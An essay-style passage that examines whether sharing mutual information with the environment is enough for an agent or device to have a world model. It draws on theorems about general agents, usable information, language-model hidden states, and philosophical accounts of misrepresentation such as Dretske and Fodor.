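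The proof is a procedure for extracting the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an experimenter wants to know the chance, p, that pressing a button in a certain state will light a lamp. The agent must press the button N times, returning to the same state each time, and it can succeed in either of two ways. If it starts with one action, the lamp must light at most k times. If it starts with a different action, the lamp must light more than k times. The first action commits the agent to one of these results, and the agent can't improve the odds afterwards, so a competent agent's first action indicates which result is more likely.

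Let p be 0.3 and N be 10. The lamp lights at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. An agent that always takes the better option chooses "more than k" when k is 0, 1 or 2, and switches to "at most k" when k reaches 3. The experimenter notes the switch and estimates p as 3/10. A worse agent, with δ = 0.5, might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

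In general, goals of depth 2N + 1 give an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048 with 100 tries and 0.005 with 10,000. Even an agent that usually fails must encode an accurate model if it stays within some fixed δ below 1 on deep enough goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for 100 tries is 0.0033, more than three times P.

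Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained the agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, then used a simpler version of the procedure that looked only at the agents' choices. With the deepest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for the least trained agents to 0.031 for the most trained. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant that the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. But these agents chose their actions using a model that they had learned explicitly. The experiment is therefore evidence that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether an agent built without one would develop it.

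### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

For randomised agents, the experimenter looks for the value of k at which the agent becomes more likely to choose "at most k" than "more than k". This requires δ to be less than 0.5, because an agent with δ = 0.5 could answer every either-or question by tossing a fair coin, and its choices would then give no information about p. The error bound is also looser than for a deterministic agent: 0.074 compared with 0.048 when P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and there are 100 tries.

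Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed. Choices between two specific sequences are enough, such as the lamp lighting r times in a row or failing to light s times in a row. The agent's best chances of achieving these are pʳ and (1 − p)ˢ, so its choices for different values of r and s narrow down p.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it can't tell where it is or whether the lamp has lit. Cifuentes explains that the goals don't require the agent to navigate. After the first action, it can move at random and will still eventually return to the right state and press the button the required number of times. Only the first choice requires skill, and the agent can achieve the goal without knowing that it has.

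This result depends on stating the goals in terms of the environment's real states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and it always observes the same thing, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody can recover them from it. The proof also depends on the agent having unlimited time. Cifuentes suggests the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

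### Exactly n log m bits

These results assume that the agent is competent at a large family of unusual goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair ask how much information an agent must carry if it is optimal at only one ordinary goal, collecting reward.

The environment has n states and m actions. Each state gives a fixed reward, and at least two states give different rewards. The agent sees the state, and its policy assigns one action to each state without using any memory, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If an observer who knows nothing about the environment treats all possible sets of transition probabilities as equally likely, the mutual information between the transition probabilities and the optimal policy is exactly n log₂ m bits. This holds whether the agent maximises its total reward over a fixed time, its long-run average reward, or a total that gives less weight to later rewards.

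The proof divides the space of all possible environments into regions according to which policy is optimal.

The sets of environments in which different policies are optimal overlap only on boundaries with no volume. This is because two policies do equally well only if the transition probabilities satisfy an exact equation, and the solutions take up no volume, just as a line on paper takes up no area. Harwood and colleagues show that the equation doesn't hold in every environment by constructing, for any two policies, an environment in which one does better than the other.

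The regions are also equal in volume. Suppose two policies differ only in state 2, where one takes action a and the other takes b. In any environment where the policy that takes a is optimal, swapping the effects of a and b in state 2 makes the other policy optimal, because it now moves through the states with the same probabilities that the first policy had before. The swap matches each environment in one region with an environment in the other, and it preserves volume because it only exchanges the labels of two actions. If the policies differ in several states, the same argument works with a swap in each.

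There are therefore mⁿ regions of equal volume. Learning which policy is optimal narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original volume, and so provides log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits of information.

With three states and two actions, the eight policies are aaa, aab, aba, abb, baa, bab, bba and bbb, where the letters give the actions in states 1, 2 and 3. Each is optimal in an eighth of the possible environments, so learning the optimal policy gives three bits. Suppose that only state 3 gives a reward, that only the next step counts, and that the agent might start in any state. Then learning that the optimal policy is aba means learning that a is more likely than b to lead to state 3 from states 1 and 3, and that b is more likely to do so from state 2. The policy doesn't determine the value of any of the twelve independent transition probabilities needed to describe the environment fully.

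The three-bit figure also depends on the observer's prior beliefs. The environment determines the optimal policy, so the mutual information between them equals the observer's uncertainty about the policy. This is three bits if the observer considers the actions equally likely to be best in each state. If the observer is already 90% sure which action is best in each state, independently for the three states, it is only 3 × 0.469 = 1.41 bits.

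### Information in a policy and information in a state

Only some of these theorems concern the agent's changing internal state, which is what the correlation view is about.

| Result | What carries the information | What the information is about |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | The regulator's response | The system's current state (possibly zero bits) |
| Wentworth | The memory, M | The system's state, E |
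| Touchette and Lloyd | The controller's state, M | The system's state, E |
| Richens and colleagues | The policy, over many goals | The environment's rules |
| Harwood and colleagues | The policy, for one goal | The environment's rules |

The agent with eight possible policies has no memory. Its internal state never changes, so I(M;X) and I(M;E) are both zero in every run, but its policy carries three bits about the rules. Another agent keeps a full recording of three coin readings and chooses its actions at random. Its internal state shares 2.27 bits with its history and 0.86 with the coin, but its policy carries no information about either the coin or the rules. So an agent can have information in its state or its policy without having it in the other, and a theorem that requires information in the policy doesn't show that an agent's state must correlate with its history.

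The two cases also use different probabilities. Information in M is an average over runs of one agent, whereas information in a policy is an average over environments, each paired with the policy that suits it. If an engineer builds every agent to follow aba regardless of where it will be used, the agent will be optimal in one environment out of eight. But its policy carries no information about that environment, because it would have been the same in any other. The three bits come from whatever matches policies to environments, whether that is training, evolution or an engineer who chooses each policy to suit its environment, so they can't be found by examining a single successful agent in a single environment.

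A defender of the correlation view could reasonably respond by counting training as part of the history. If the rules of the environment can influence the policy only through training, the data processing inequality requires the training experience to contain at least three bits about the rules. The agent's fixed machinery would then correlate with its past, as the defender claims. But the theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, however it became so, and this response doesn't cover information provided by a designer or evolution. In Cifuentes's extreme case, where every state looks the same, the agent can't have learned the transition probabilities from its own observations, because the observations would have been the same under any rules.

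### What the reader has to know

Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing side of a triangle connecting policies, goals and world models. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its policy and a world model. Their procedure recovers the world model from the policy and the goal.

In the three-state example, suppose an observer sees the policy aba and knows that it is optimal, but not whether the agent is trying to reach state 3 on the next step or to avoid it. If the agent is avoiding state 3, every comparison between actions is reversed. When both goals are equally likely, the policy gives the observer two bits instead of three, and the observer can't tell for any single state which action is more likely to lead to state 3. If the observer has no reason to think the policy is good at anything, the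 policy gives no information, because any of the eight policies could turn up in any environment.

An agent needs as much information to fail as badly as possible in every environment as it needs to succeed, so the information is not a sign of success. If we reverse the rewards so that the best states become the worst, the new rewards still differ between states, and the theorem still applies. The optimal policy for the new rewards is the worst possible policy for the old ones, so the worst policy also carries exactly n log₂ m bits.

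An observer might try to fit a model to the agent's behaviour without assuming that the agent is competent. According to theorems such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, an agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves as if it had certain beliefs and desires. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to fit beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random, which doesn't need to have learned anything about the world. They do offer a version of their own theorem that recovers the agent's own picture of the world, accurate or not. But this version assumes the point in dispute, that the agent has such a picture and acts on it fairly consistently.

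So the theorems depend on assumptions about the agent's goal and competence, which proponents of the correlation view hoped to avoid. The definition of mutual information doesn't have to include these assumptions, but in the theorems they fix the probabilities used to calculate it.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Even where success requires information, a model may require more than information. If we cut the wire between the memory and the hand of the coin controller that stores the count, the count still shares 0.86 bits of information with the coin, but the controller no longer reduces the coin's entropy. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality allows this because it sets only an upper limit on how much a controller can reduce entropy with a given amount of information.

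The same gap exists in the theorem about general agents. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows. If an agent were just a huge table listing the right action for every history and goal, an experimenter could extract the transition probabilities from it as easily as from an agent that works out its choices. But the experimenter would compare the answers and calculate p, while the table would have no step that predicts anything.

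Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem, about agents whose goals concern only the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the result it wants, but not how likely that result is. Its policy is compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability, so they conclude that it need not have learned a world model. The theorem about reward also covers agents that look only one step ahead, as long as they might start in any state, so their policies carry the full n log₂ m bits. With three states and two actions, such an agent carries three bits of information about its environment but has no world model in Richens and colleagues' sense.

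## Which objects would count as having models if correlation were enough?

An object can share information with its surroundings without being an agent, let alone a successful one. Flint (2021), in *The accumulation of knowledge*, collects examples of such objects as objections to equating knowledge with mutual information. They count equally against the view that correlation is enough for having a model.

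In the earlier example of the sealed container, a computer with a camera finds an object and stores its location. The light that enters the camera also strikes the computer's casing, where a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time, the casing collects marks that depend on where the object is. By the standard of mutual information, the casing could have as good a model of the object's location as the memory chip inside it, and so could any other surface that faces the object.

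Flint's other early example is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer seems to be learning about itself, but its mutual information with itself doesn't measure that learning. Any variable M shares all its entropy with itself, so I(M;M) = H(M) before, during and after the drawing. The same equality holds for a rock, so by this measure a rock is also a perfect map of itself.

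The self-mapping computer is the easier case. One of Flint's readers asked whether some part of the computer would be gaining knowledge about the whole, and in a simple example, it does. Suppose the processor has one of 1,024 equally likely layouts, and the memory for the diagram starts blank. The computer's total entropy is 10 bits both before and after the drawing, but the mutual information between the diagram and the processor rises from zero to 10 bits. The puzzle arises only if the same variable appears on both sides of the comparison. The casing is harder to deal with because it and the object are separate things.

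### The recorder and the cipher

No memory can share more information with the history than the history's entropy, H(X). In the coin example, the full recording reaches this limit at 2.27 bits, compared with 1.84 for the count and 1.00 for the majority vote. If more shared information makes a better model, the recording is the best possible model of the history, although the agent has worked nothing out from its readings. If we measure information about the coin instead, a summary can at best match the recording, because of the data processing inequality.

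Language models are a real example. They read a prompt as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each token. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that in a standard transformer, the usual design for these models, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. The hidden state at the last token alone therefore has the maximum mutual information with the prompt.

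In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different hidden states. Random weights therefore give the prompts different states with probability one, and training by gradient descent keeps them different. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same state.

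The theorem covers an untrained network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but its last hidden state keeps all the information in the prompt. If correlation with the history were enough for a world model, the network would already have one that training could not improve.

A state can keep information that is hard to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each exactly, in 28 seconds on average, from the small version of GPT-2 by trying tokens and checking which one reproduced the observed state. They needed the hidden states at every position, and they leave open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last state alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also attributes the difficulty to computation, since each set of states comes from exactly one input. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls hidden states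 a "functionally lossless copy" of the input, but leaves open how the recoverable information relates to the parts of the state that the model uses for prediction.

Encryption widens this gap. Suppose that instead of its three readings, the coin agent stores whether the first two differ, whether the last two differ, and whether the number of heads is odd. Anyone who knows this scheme can recover the readings, so the scrambled recording still shares 2.27 bits with the history and 0.86 with the coin. A strong cipher is much harder to undo. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans. Without the key, the messages are useless to anyone with limited computing power.

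### Fine and coarse descriptions

A defender of the correlation view can accept all this, as duck_master did with the orbiting rock, and say that the casing has a model at a fine level of description but not at a coarse one. This reply doesn't work for the recorder or the cipher, because their digits are as easy to see as those in any other computer memory, so the defender must accept that both have models even at the coarse level.

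A more selective reply is to count only correlations that survive small disturbances. One of Flint's readers expected less precise measurement to erase the casing's information about the object but not the computer's. Another compared a rock on the moon with a ship whose crew is mapping a coastline. If the rock had started a few atoms to the left, it would have ended up with different marks, but the same shift wouldn't have changed the ship's map.

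This condition excludes the rock and the casing. However, it lets in a carpet that has faded everywhere except under a table, since the pattern records the table's position for years and survives foot traffic. It also lets in the recorder, because engineers design digital storage to withstand small disturbances. And it would exclude a delicate memory that stored each digit in a single electron, even if a computer relied on that memory for everything it did.

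The evidence on language models is mixed. Nikolaou and colleagues stored each weight of three models in fewer bits, a crude kind of rounding, and found that the smallest distance between hidden states increased. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions, but it measures the distance between states relative to the difference between their prompts. In the worst cases, this relative distance can shrink substantially with longer prompts and aggressive rounding. Under a robustness condition, a network might therefore count as a recorder of short prompts but not of long ones.

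### Unknown background noise

Another of Flint's readers doubted that the casing shares much information with the object. The reader compared the casing to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length. Let A be one bit about the object's location, B one bit summing up everything else that affects a spot on the casing, and C = A ⊕ B the mark on that spot, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. If B is a fair coin toss independent of A, then C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is, so the mutual information I(C;A) is 0. Because nobody knows what other light and heat reached the casing, the marks may carry no information about the object.

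The cipher in the recorder example destroyed no information because it used the same scheme in every run, whereas a one-time pad uses a new key each time.

The reply works only if the background is perfectly random. If B is 0 with probability 0.9, the mark shares 0.53 bits with A. Suppose instead that ten independent influences can each flip the mark, each with probability 0.1. The mark then matches A with probability (1 + 0.8¹⁰)/2 = 0.554, and they share 0.008 bits. Adding more influences reduces this further but never to zero. If any mutual information above zero is enough for a model, the casing still has one, though a very poor one. The background may also leave traces elsewhere on the casing, and anyone who inferred B from those traces could combine it with C to recover A.

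The same reader also argued that the marks do carry information about the object to someone who knows the background conditions. Photographic film, for example, is useful because the photographer controls the other light that reaches it. The casing and the film would then differ partly in what somebody knows about them, not only in what happened to them, which is awkward for the correlation view.

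### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues build the reader into the definition. They start with a predictive family, V, which is the set of all prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes a memory state m and assigns a probability to every possible environment state e. The uncertainty that remains for this reader is the average surprise under the best rule available:

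H_V(E|M) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[m](e).

The same formula with no memory to look at gives H_V(E), and the usable information is the difference:

I_V(M→E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E|M).

Xu and colleagues also require that the reader can always ignore M, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible rule, I_V is the ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the reader of the coin agent's memory can look at only one or two digits, and can choose which. The vote fills one digit and leaves the other two blank.

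| What M holds | One digit | Two digits | All three digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled recording | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Full recording | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Majority vote | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

In the scrambled recording, the only digit that helps by itself is the one that records whether the number of heads is odd. It identifies the right face with probability 0.756, which gives 0.20 bits. In the full recording, each digit is a single reading and gives 0.53 bits. Replacing the full recording with the vote raises the information available to someone who reads only one digit from 0.53 to 0.82 bits, while the mutual information falls from 0.86 to 0.82 bits.

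Mutual information can't rise in this way because it is defined for the best possible reader, who could have computed the vote from the recording. The one-digit reader can't compute the vote, so it gains when someone else does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, whereas *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The disagreement is mostly about words, because the inequality is a theorem about I, and I_V is a different quantity.

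Usable information is not symmetric either. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse, so a reader limited to feasible computations can get the output from the input but not the input from the output. Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a simple enough family of rules, the estimate from a sample gets close to the true value as the sample grows. This avoids the problem of the rock whose exact state never repeats, because a simple rule can't treat every state as a separate case.

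This is the best reply because it ranks the vote above the recording and the recording above the cipher, at least for weak readers. However, it makes the amount of usable information depend on who is reading. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, give an example from Etsy, an online marketplace. They measured how well a listing's text lets a language model predict whether an AI agent would select the product. Listings from after ChatGPT's release contained 0.143 bits more of this machine-usable information than earlier ones, but a study with human readers found little or no change.

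For an agent, the obvious reader is the rest of the agent, so one could ask how much the machinery that chooses its actions can extract from M. The casing would then have no model, because nothing in it reads the marks. But this defense adds a user to the definition, which the correlation view was supposed to do without.

Usable information also requires someone to choose E, the thing that the memory is about. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) proposes a measure that needs no such target. It divides the information in a dataset into a part that looks random to an observer with limited computing power and a part that the observer can learn as a pattern. Epiplexity is the amount of pattern. More exactly, the data can be described by a model plus whatever the model fails to predict, and epiplexity is the size of the model in the shortest such description that the observer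 has time to use. A file of random passwords has a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Flint asked a commenter why a statement of the deepest laws of physics gives power to whoever receives it while a random string doesn't, even though both may be impossible to compress. Epiplexity separates noise from learnable structure, but Finzi and colleagues say it doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. It also doesn't separate a recorder from a learner. A raw recording of a busy street contains plenty of structure for an observer to learn, even though the device that made it has learned none.

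### Whose probabilities?

Because mutual information is an average over possible runs, it can change while the agent stays the same. Suppose the coin agent stores its last reading. With a fair coin, the memory shares 0.53 bits with the coin. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, it shares 0.21 bits, and with a two-headed coin it shares none. The sensor and memory work the same way in all three cases, and the memory might hold the same "heads" in each. So on the correlation view, whether the agent has a model of the coin depends on what else could have happened.

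In Flint's reruns of the container, the experimenter chooses how often the object is in each place. If the experimenter uses eight places equally often, a computer that always finds the object has three bits of mutual information with the object's location. With two places used equally often, the mutual information is one bit, and if the object is in the same place every time, it is zero.

Other choices have drawbacks. Using the frequencies found in nature requires deciding which situations count as repetitions of this one. Using the agent's own probabilities assumes the beliefs that mutual information was meant to explain. The most promising choice is the range of conditions under which evolution or training shaped the agent, because past events settle what those conditions were. But nothing shaped the casing to respond to objects in containers, so this choice means abandoning the claim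 that the view applies to everything from rocks to brains.

The problem remains when we look at one occasion at a time. Frey and Ethayarajh use a pointwise version of usable information, which compares the probability the best rule assigns to the true answer with and without the input. They note that the same case generally gets a different value when it comes from a different distribution, because the best rule changes.

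Chloe Thompson, commenting on Flint's opening post, tried to avoid probabilities by using Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the string x. If r describes a region and x describes a fact about the world, the knowledge that r contains about x is K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given r. This definition applies to a single object on a single occasion, so somebody could use it to assess an inscribed rock from outer space without knowing how the inscription was made. Under the same definition, a dot placed at random on a map contains knowledge of an object's position if it lands in the right place. Thompson welcomed this result.

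She withdrew the proposal soon afterwards. A short program can take an extremely long time to run, so the measure doesn't account for the effort needed to use the information. Its average over many cases is also close to ordinary mutual information. In addition, the value of K depends on the programming language, up to a constant, and for a fact as small as an object's location, that constant could be larger than the quantity being measured.

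### Digital abstraction layers

Flint made two more attempts to find a definition. In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, he starts from the idea that some ways of grouping a system's detailed physical states are more natural than others. A grouping is a digital abstraction layer if knowing the system's current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a computer's memory cell have countless possible arrangements, but predicting what the computer will do requires knowing only whether each cell is "high" or "low".

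Flint's clearest example comes from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Somebody has built giant cells out of thousands of small ones so that the giant cells obey the same rules. Knowing which giant cells are on is enough to predict which will be on next, but knowing only whether each row of small cells has an odd number switched on is not.

On this proposal, a region has knowledge to the extent that its high-level state, meaning the group its detailed state falls into, shares information with the detailed state of the whole system. Computers, genomes and perhaps brains qualify. The casing has no high-level states of this kind, so its marks don't count as knowledge.

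A reader found a mistake in the mathematics. The whole system includes the region, so its detailed state determines the region's high-level state, and the mutual information between the two states equals the entropy of the high-level state. A memory containing three random binary digits would therefore score three bits, even if the digits were unrelated to anything outside the memory. Flint, who had thought the layers would solve the problem of self-knowledge, accepted the point. Leaving the region out of "the whole system" would repair the definition, since random digits would then score zero.

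Flint rejects the proposal because the repair doesn't solve the problem of the recorder. A computer that stores every camera image has the same kind of abstraction layer as one that turns the images into a map, and the first shares at least as much information with its environment. Building a model from observations adds no new observations, so under this definition it can never increase a system's knowledge.

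### Precipitation of action

The other attempt, in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, looks at what the system does instead of at mutual information. Flint imagines a computer that must send a message to a satellite and has power for only one transmission. At first it has a fair chance of success wherever the satellite is. As it narrows down the position, its chances improve if the satellite is where it estimates and worsen if the satellite is elsewhere. On this account, knowledge makes an agent's performance depend on which state the world is in.

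To measure this, Flint suggests "kidnapping" the agent. An experimenter suddenly moves it to a different environment and compares its performance there with how it would have done if it had started there. The worse the kidnapped agent does by comparison, over many such moves, the more knowledge it had of the old environment.

Suppose a computer-driven go-kart uses a camera to work out the shape of the next bend and plans its steering. If the experimenter swaps a right-hand bend for a left-hand one just as the kart enters it, the kart takes the bend badly. The swap doesn't affect the performance of a simpler kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course. Adding a hard drive that records every sensor reading gives the simple kart more mutual information with the track than the planning kart has, but the swap still doesn't affect how well it drives. The test therefore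 doesn't count the recording as a model, which is what Flint wanted.

Other kinds of dependence on the past can pass the test without being knowledge. A kart that moves from a wet track to a dry one may skid for a while on its wet tyres, and so do worse than if it had started on the dry track, but the water on its tyres is not knowledge of the wet track. The test can also miss general knowledge. If a kart learns on one track how its brakes respond, it may do better on the next track than a kart that has only just started there.

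Flint himself rejects the test because of a case in which a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action ever depends on the map, so there is no performance to compare. Yet anyone on board could have seen the map taking shape, and Flint finds it strange to deny that it was knowledge. The test would also come too late for his robot vacuum cleaner, because he wants to know what the robot has learned before it acts.

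A commenter replied that the ship and the recorder should be treated alike. Somebody could also retrieve the simple kart's hard drive and find accurate recordings on it, so if an unused map is knowledge, unused recordings should be too. The only remaining difference the commenter saw was how much computation it takes to use each one to make a better decision. A navigator can read the coastline straight off the map, but has to work out the shape of a track from raw sensor data. That difference exists whether or not the ship sinks, but measuring it requires deciding what kind of reader the map is for.

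## Can a state that only correlates with the world be mistaken about it?

If a ship's crew draws a bay where the coast has a headland, their map is mistaken whether or not anyone reads it. It is much harder to say what would make an internal state mistaken if we know only what it correlates with.

### Swapping the labels

Suppose an engineer wires the coin agent's memory backwards, so that it stores "tails" when the last reading is heads and vice versa. The readings are right 90% of the time, so the label in memory is now wrong 90% of the time. But the memory still shares 0.53 bits of information with the coin.

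The reason is visible in another way of writing mutual information:

I(M;E) = Σ p(m,e) log₂ [ p(m,e) / (p(m) p(e)) ].

The sum runs over every pair of memory state and coin face. Renaming the memory states only reorders the terms, so the total stays the same.

The swap can greatly change what the agent achieves. The controller that turns the coin over whenever its memory holds "tails" normally leaves the coin showing heads 90% of the time, but with the backwards wiring it leaves the coin showing tails 90% of the time. The coin's entropy falls by 0.53 bits in both cases.

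The probabilities of individual states are more informative than the total. When the backwards memory holds "tails", the probability that the coin shows heads is 0.9. Skyrms identifies a signal's content with how it changes probabilities, and on that view this state favours heads. The memory is then not mistaken, and "tails" is the engineer's misleading name for a state that means heads. We can call the memory wrong only after establishing which state means which face.

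A stopped clock's hands share no information with the time, yet they show the right time twice a day. Dretske, in *The Metaphysics of Information*, argues that the clock conveys no information even then, because nobody could learn the time from it. Floridi (2010), in *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, thinks that someone who looks at a stopped watch at the right moment is informed of the time but doesn't know it. On either view, being right is different from sharing information, because the clock can be right without sharing any.

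### Why information cannot be mistaken

On Dretske's strict definition, a signal carries the information that p only if p is true. Floridi notes that "Mary is informed that p" implies p, while "Mary believes that p" does not. If a state's only content is the information it carries, a state that fails to match the world has less content rather than false content.

Representations can be false. Dretske gives the example of a woman, Judith, who says she was at home on the night of a crime. Her listeners know at once how she has represented her whereabouts, but they don't know whether she has given them any information until they find out whether what she said is true. Many philosophers think that something is a representation only if it could misrepresent in this way.

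Dropping the demand for certainty gives defenders of the correlation view a good answer to the objection that correlation leaves no room for error. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that error is possible if a belief has the content p exactly when the belief and p are positively correlated. In the coin example, a stored reading of heads raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9, so it would mean heads and be false 10% of the time.

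But the rule gives a state too many contents. A majority vote for heads raises the probability that the coin shows heads from 0.5 to 0.972. It also raises the probability that the first reading was heads from 0.5 to 0.91, and the probability that at least two readings were heads from 0.5 to 1. Suppose the coin shows tails and the readings are tails, heads, heads. The vote is then wrong about the coin and wrong about the first reading, but right that at least two readings were heads. Whether the vote is mistaken depends on which of these is its content.

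### The frog and the disjunction problem

The same difficulty affects theories based on causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates it with a crude causal theory, on which an internal state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has caused the state, its content must be something like "a cat or a small fox", so Joan is not mistaken. Every apparent error widens the content in the same way, so on this theory the state can never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction.

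*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about research into the inner workings of neural networks, describes an activation pattern that responds to horses and sometimes to cows at night. An investigator who has only the correlations can't tell whether the pattern is a horse detector that makes mistakes or a faultless detector of horses-or-cows-at-night.

The standard example is a frog that feeds itself by snapping at small, dark, moving things. Its visual system goes into a certain state just before it snaps. Fodor imagines a pond where all the small, dark, moving things are flies and all the flies are small, dark and moving. The state then shares exactly as much information with the presence of a fly as with the presence of something small, dark and moving. If flies are also the frog's only food there, the state shares the same amount with the presence of food. Yet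 what would count as a mistake depends on which of the three the state represents.

| What the frog snaps at | "Frog food" | "A fly" | "Something small, dark and moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | right | right | right |
| A small, edible beetle | right | wrong | right |
| A drifting speck of ash | wrong | wrong | right |
| An experimenter's hand | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Observing the frog in a more varied pond wouldn't settle what its state represents. The state would then correlate better with one candidate than with the others, but choosing whatever it correlates with best picks the wrong kind of thing. The fly affects the frog's brain only through light and the frog's eyes, so by the data processing inequality, the brain state shares at least as much information with the pattern on the retina as with the fly. Similarly, the coin agent's vote shares 1 bit with its readings and only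 0.82 bits with the coin. The best correlation will usually be with something close to the sensor, and the state will hardly ever be wrong about that. But a person who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object rather than a pattern of light, since they may try to sit on it. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call it "the hard problem" to solve the disjunction and distality problems together using only probabilities and causes. They examine 8 basic theories and 240 hybrids and report that some can do it, so the task may not be hopeless. But a successful theory needs a rule for choosing one content among the many things a state correlates with, and the amount of mutual information does not provide one.

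Fodor's own solution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls the asymmetric dependency theory, is based on how the causal links depend on each other. If horses stopped triggering the "horse" state, cows at night would stop triggering it too, but horses would still trigger it even if cows never did. The state therefore means "horse". This makes error possible, but the theory depends on what would happen if one of the links were broken, which a table of how often things occur together doesn't include.

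### Nested information

If a state carries the information that p, and p guarantees q, then the state also carries the information that q, unless q was already certain. This follows from the definition, because a state that makes p certain also makes q certain. In Dretske's examples, a signal that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and a parallelogram, and the sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and therefore that somebody is pressing the button.

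Beliefs don't nest the way information does. Someone can believe that a figure is a square without having heard of parallelograms. A child can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains oxygen atoms, although every signal that carries the first piece of information carries the second. Dretske's definition can separate properties that go together by accident, but not properties connected by law. If all the spheres in a room merely happen to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that something is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic.

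Replacing certainty with positive correlation removes the strict nesting but causes the reverse problem. Suppose a signal shows that a die roll is three or less. The probability of a two rises from 1/6 to 1/3, while the probability of an even number falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A state produced by this signal would have "it is a two" among its contents but not "it is even". Yet a person who believed that the die showed a two, and understood what "even" means, would almost certainly not think an odd number more likely.

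Dretske deals with nested information by considering what a state responds to as well as what information it carries. A child who has learned to identify water won't apply the word "water" to rust or air, though both contain oxygen. The signals that trained the child carried information about oxygen, but the properties that carried it did not cause the child's response.

He also thinks that belief requires discarding information. A person who glances round a crowded room may see 28 people without believing that there are 28, because they didn't count. Their experience contained that information, along with much else. To recognise the letter A, a computer has to ignore the letter's size, colour and position and go into the same state for every A. If it only passed on what it received, it would recognise nothing. This is a reason to rank the coin agent's majority vote above its full recording,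 even though the recording has more mutual information with the history.

### Learning what a bird is

Dretske's first account of error starts from a map. A patch of blue ink means water even if the mapmaker put it in the wrong place, because mapmakers have given blue ink the function of carrying information about water. Dretske argues that structures in the brain acquire such functions through learning, without anyone assigning them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief, because the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to carry information about birds.

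The weak point is the claim about what the structure developed to do. If an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, it would have triggered the same structure. Why, then, did the child learn "bird" and not "bird or aeroplane"? One can answer that the teacher would have corrected the mistake, but then the content depends on what the teacher would have done as well as on the information the child received.

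A commenter on the dialogue about neural networks makes the same point about evolution. If none of a person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, selection never acted against responding to one as if it were a horse. The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead, so that the response counts as a malfunction if it stops after a friend points out the cow's horns. But then whether someone is mistaken now could depend on whether they ever meet such a friend.

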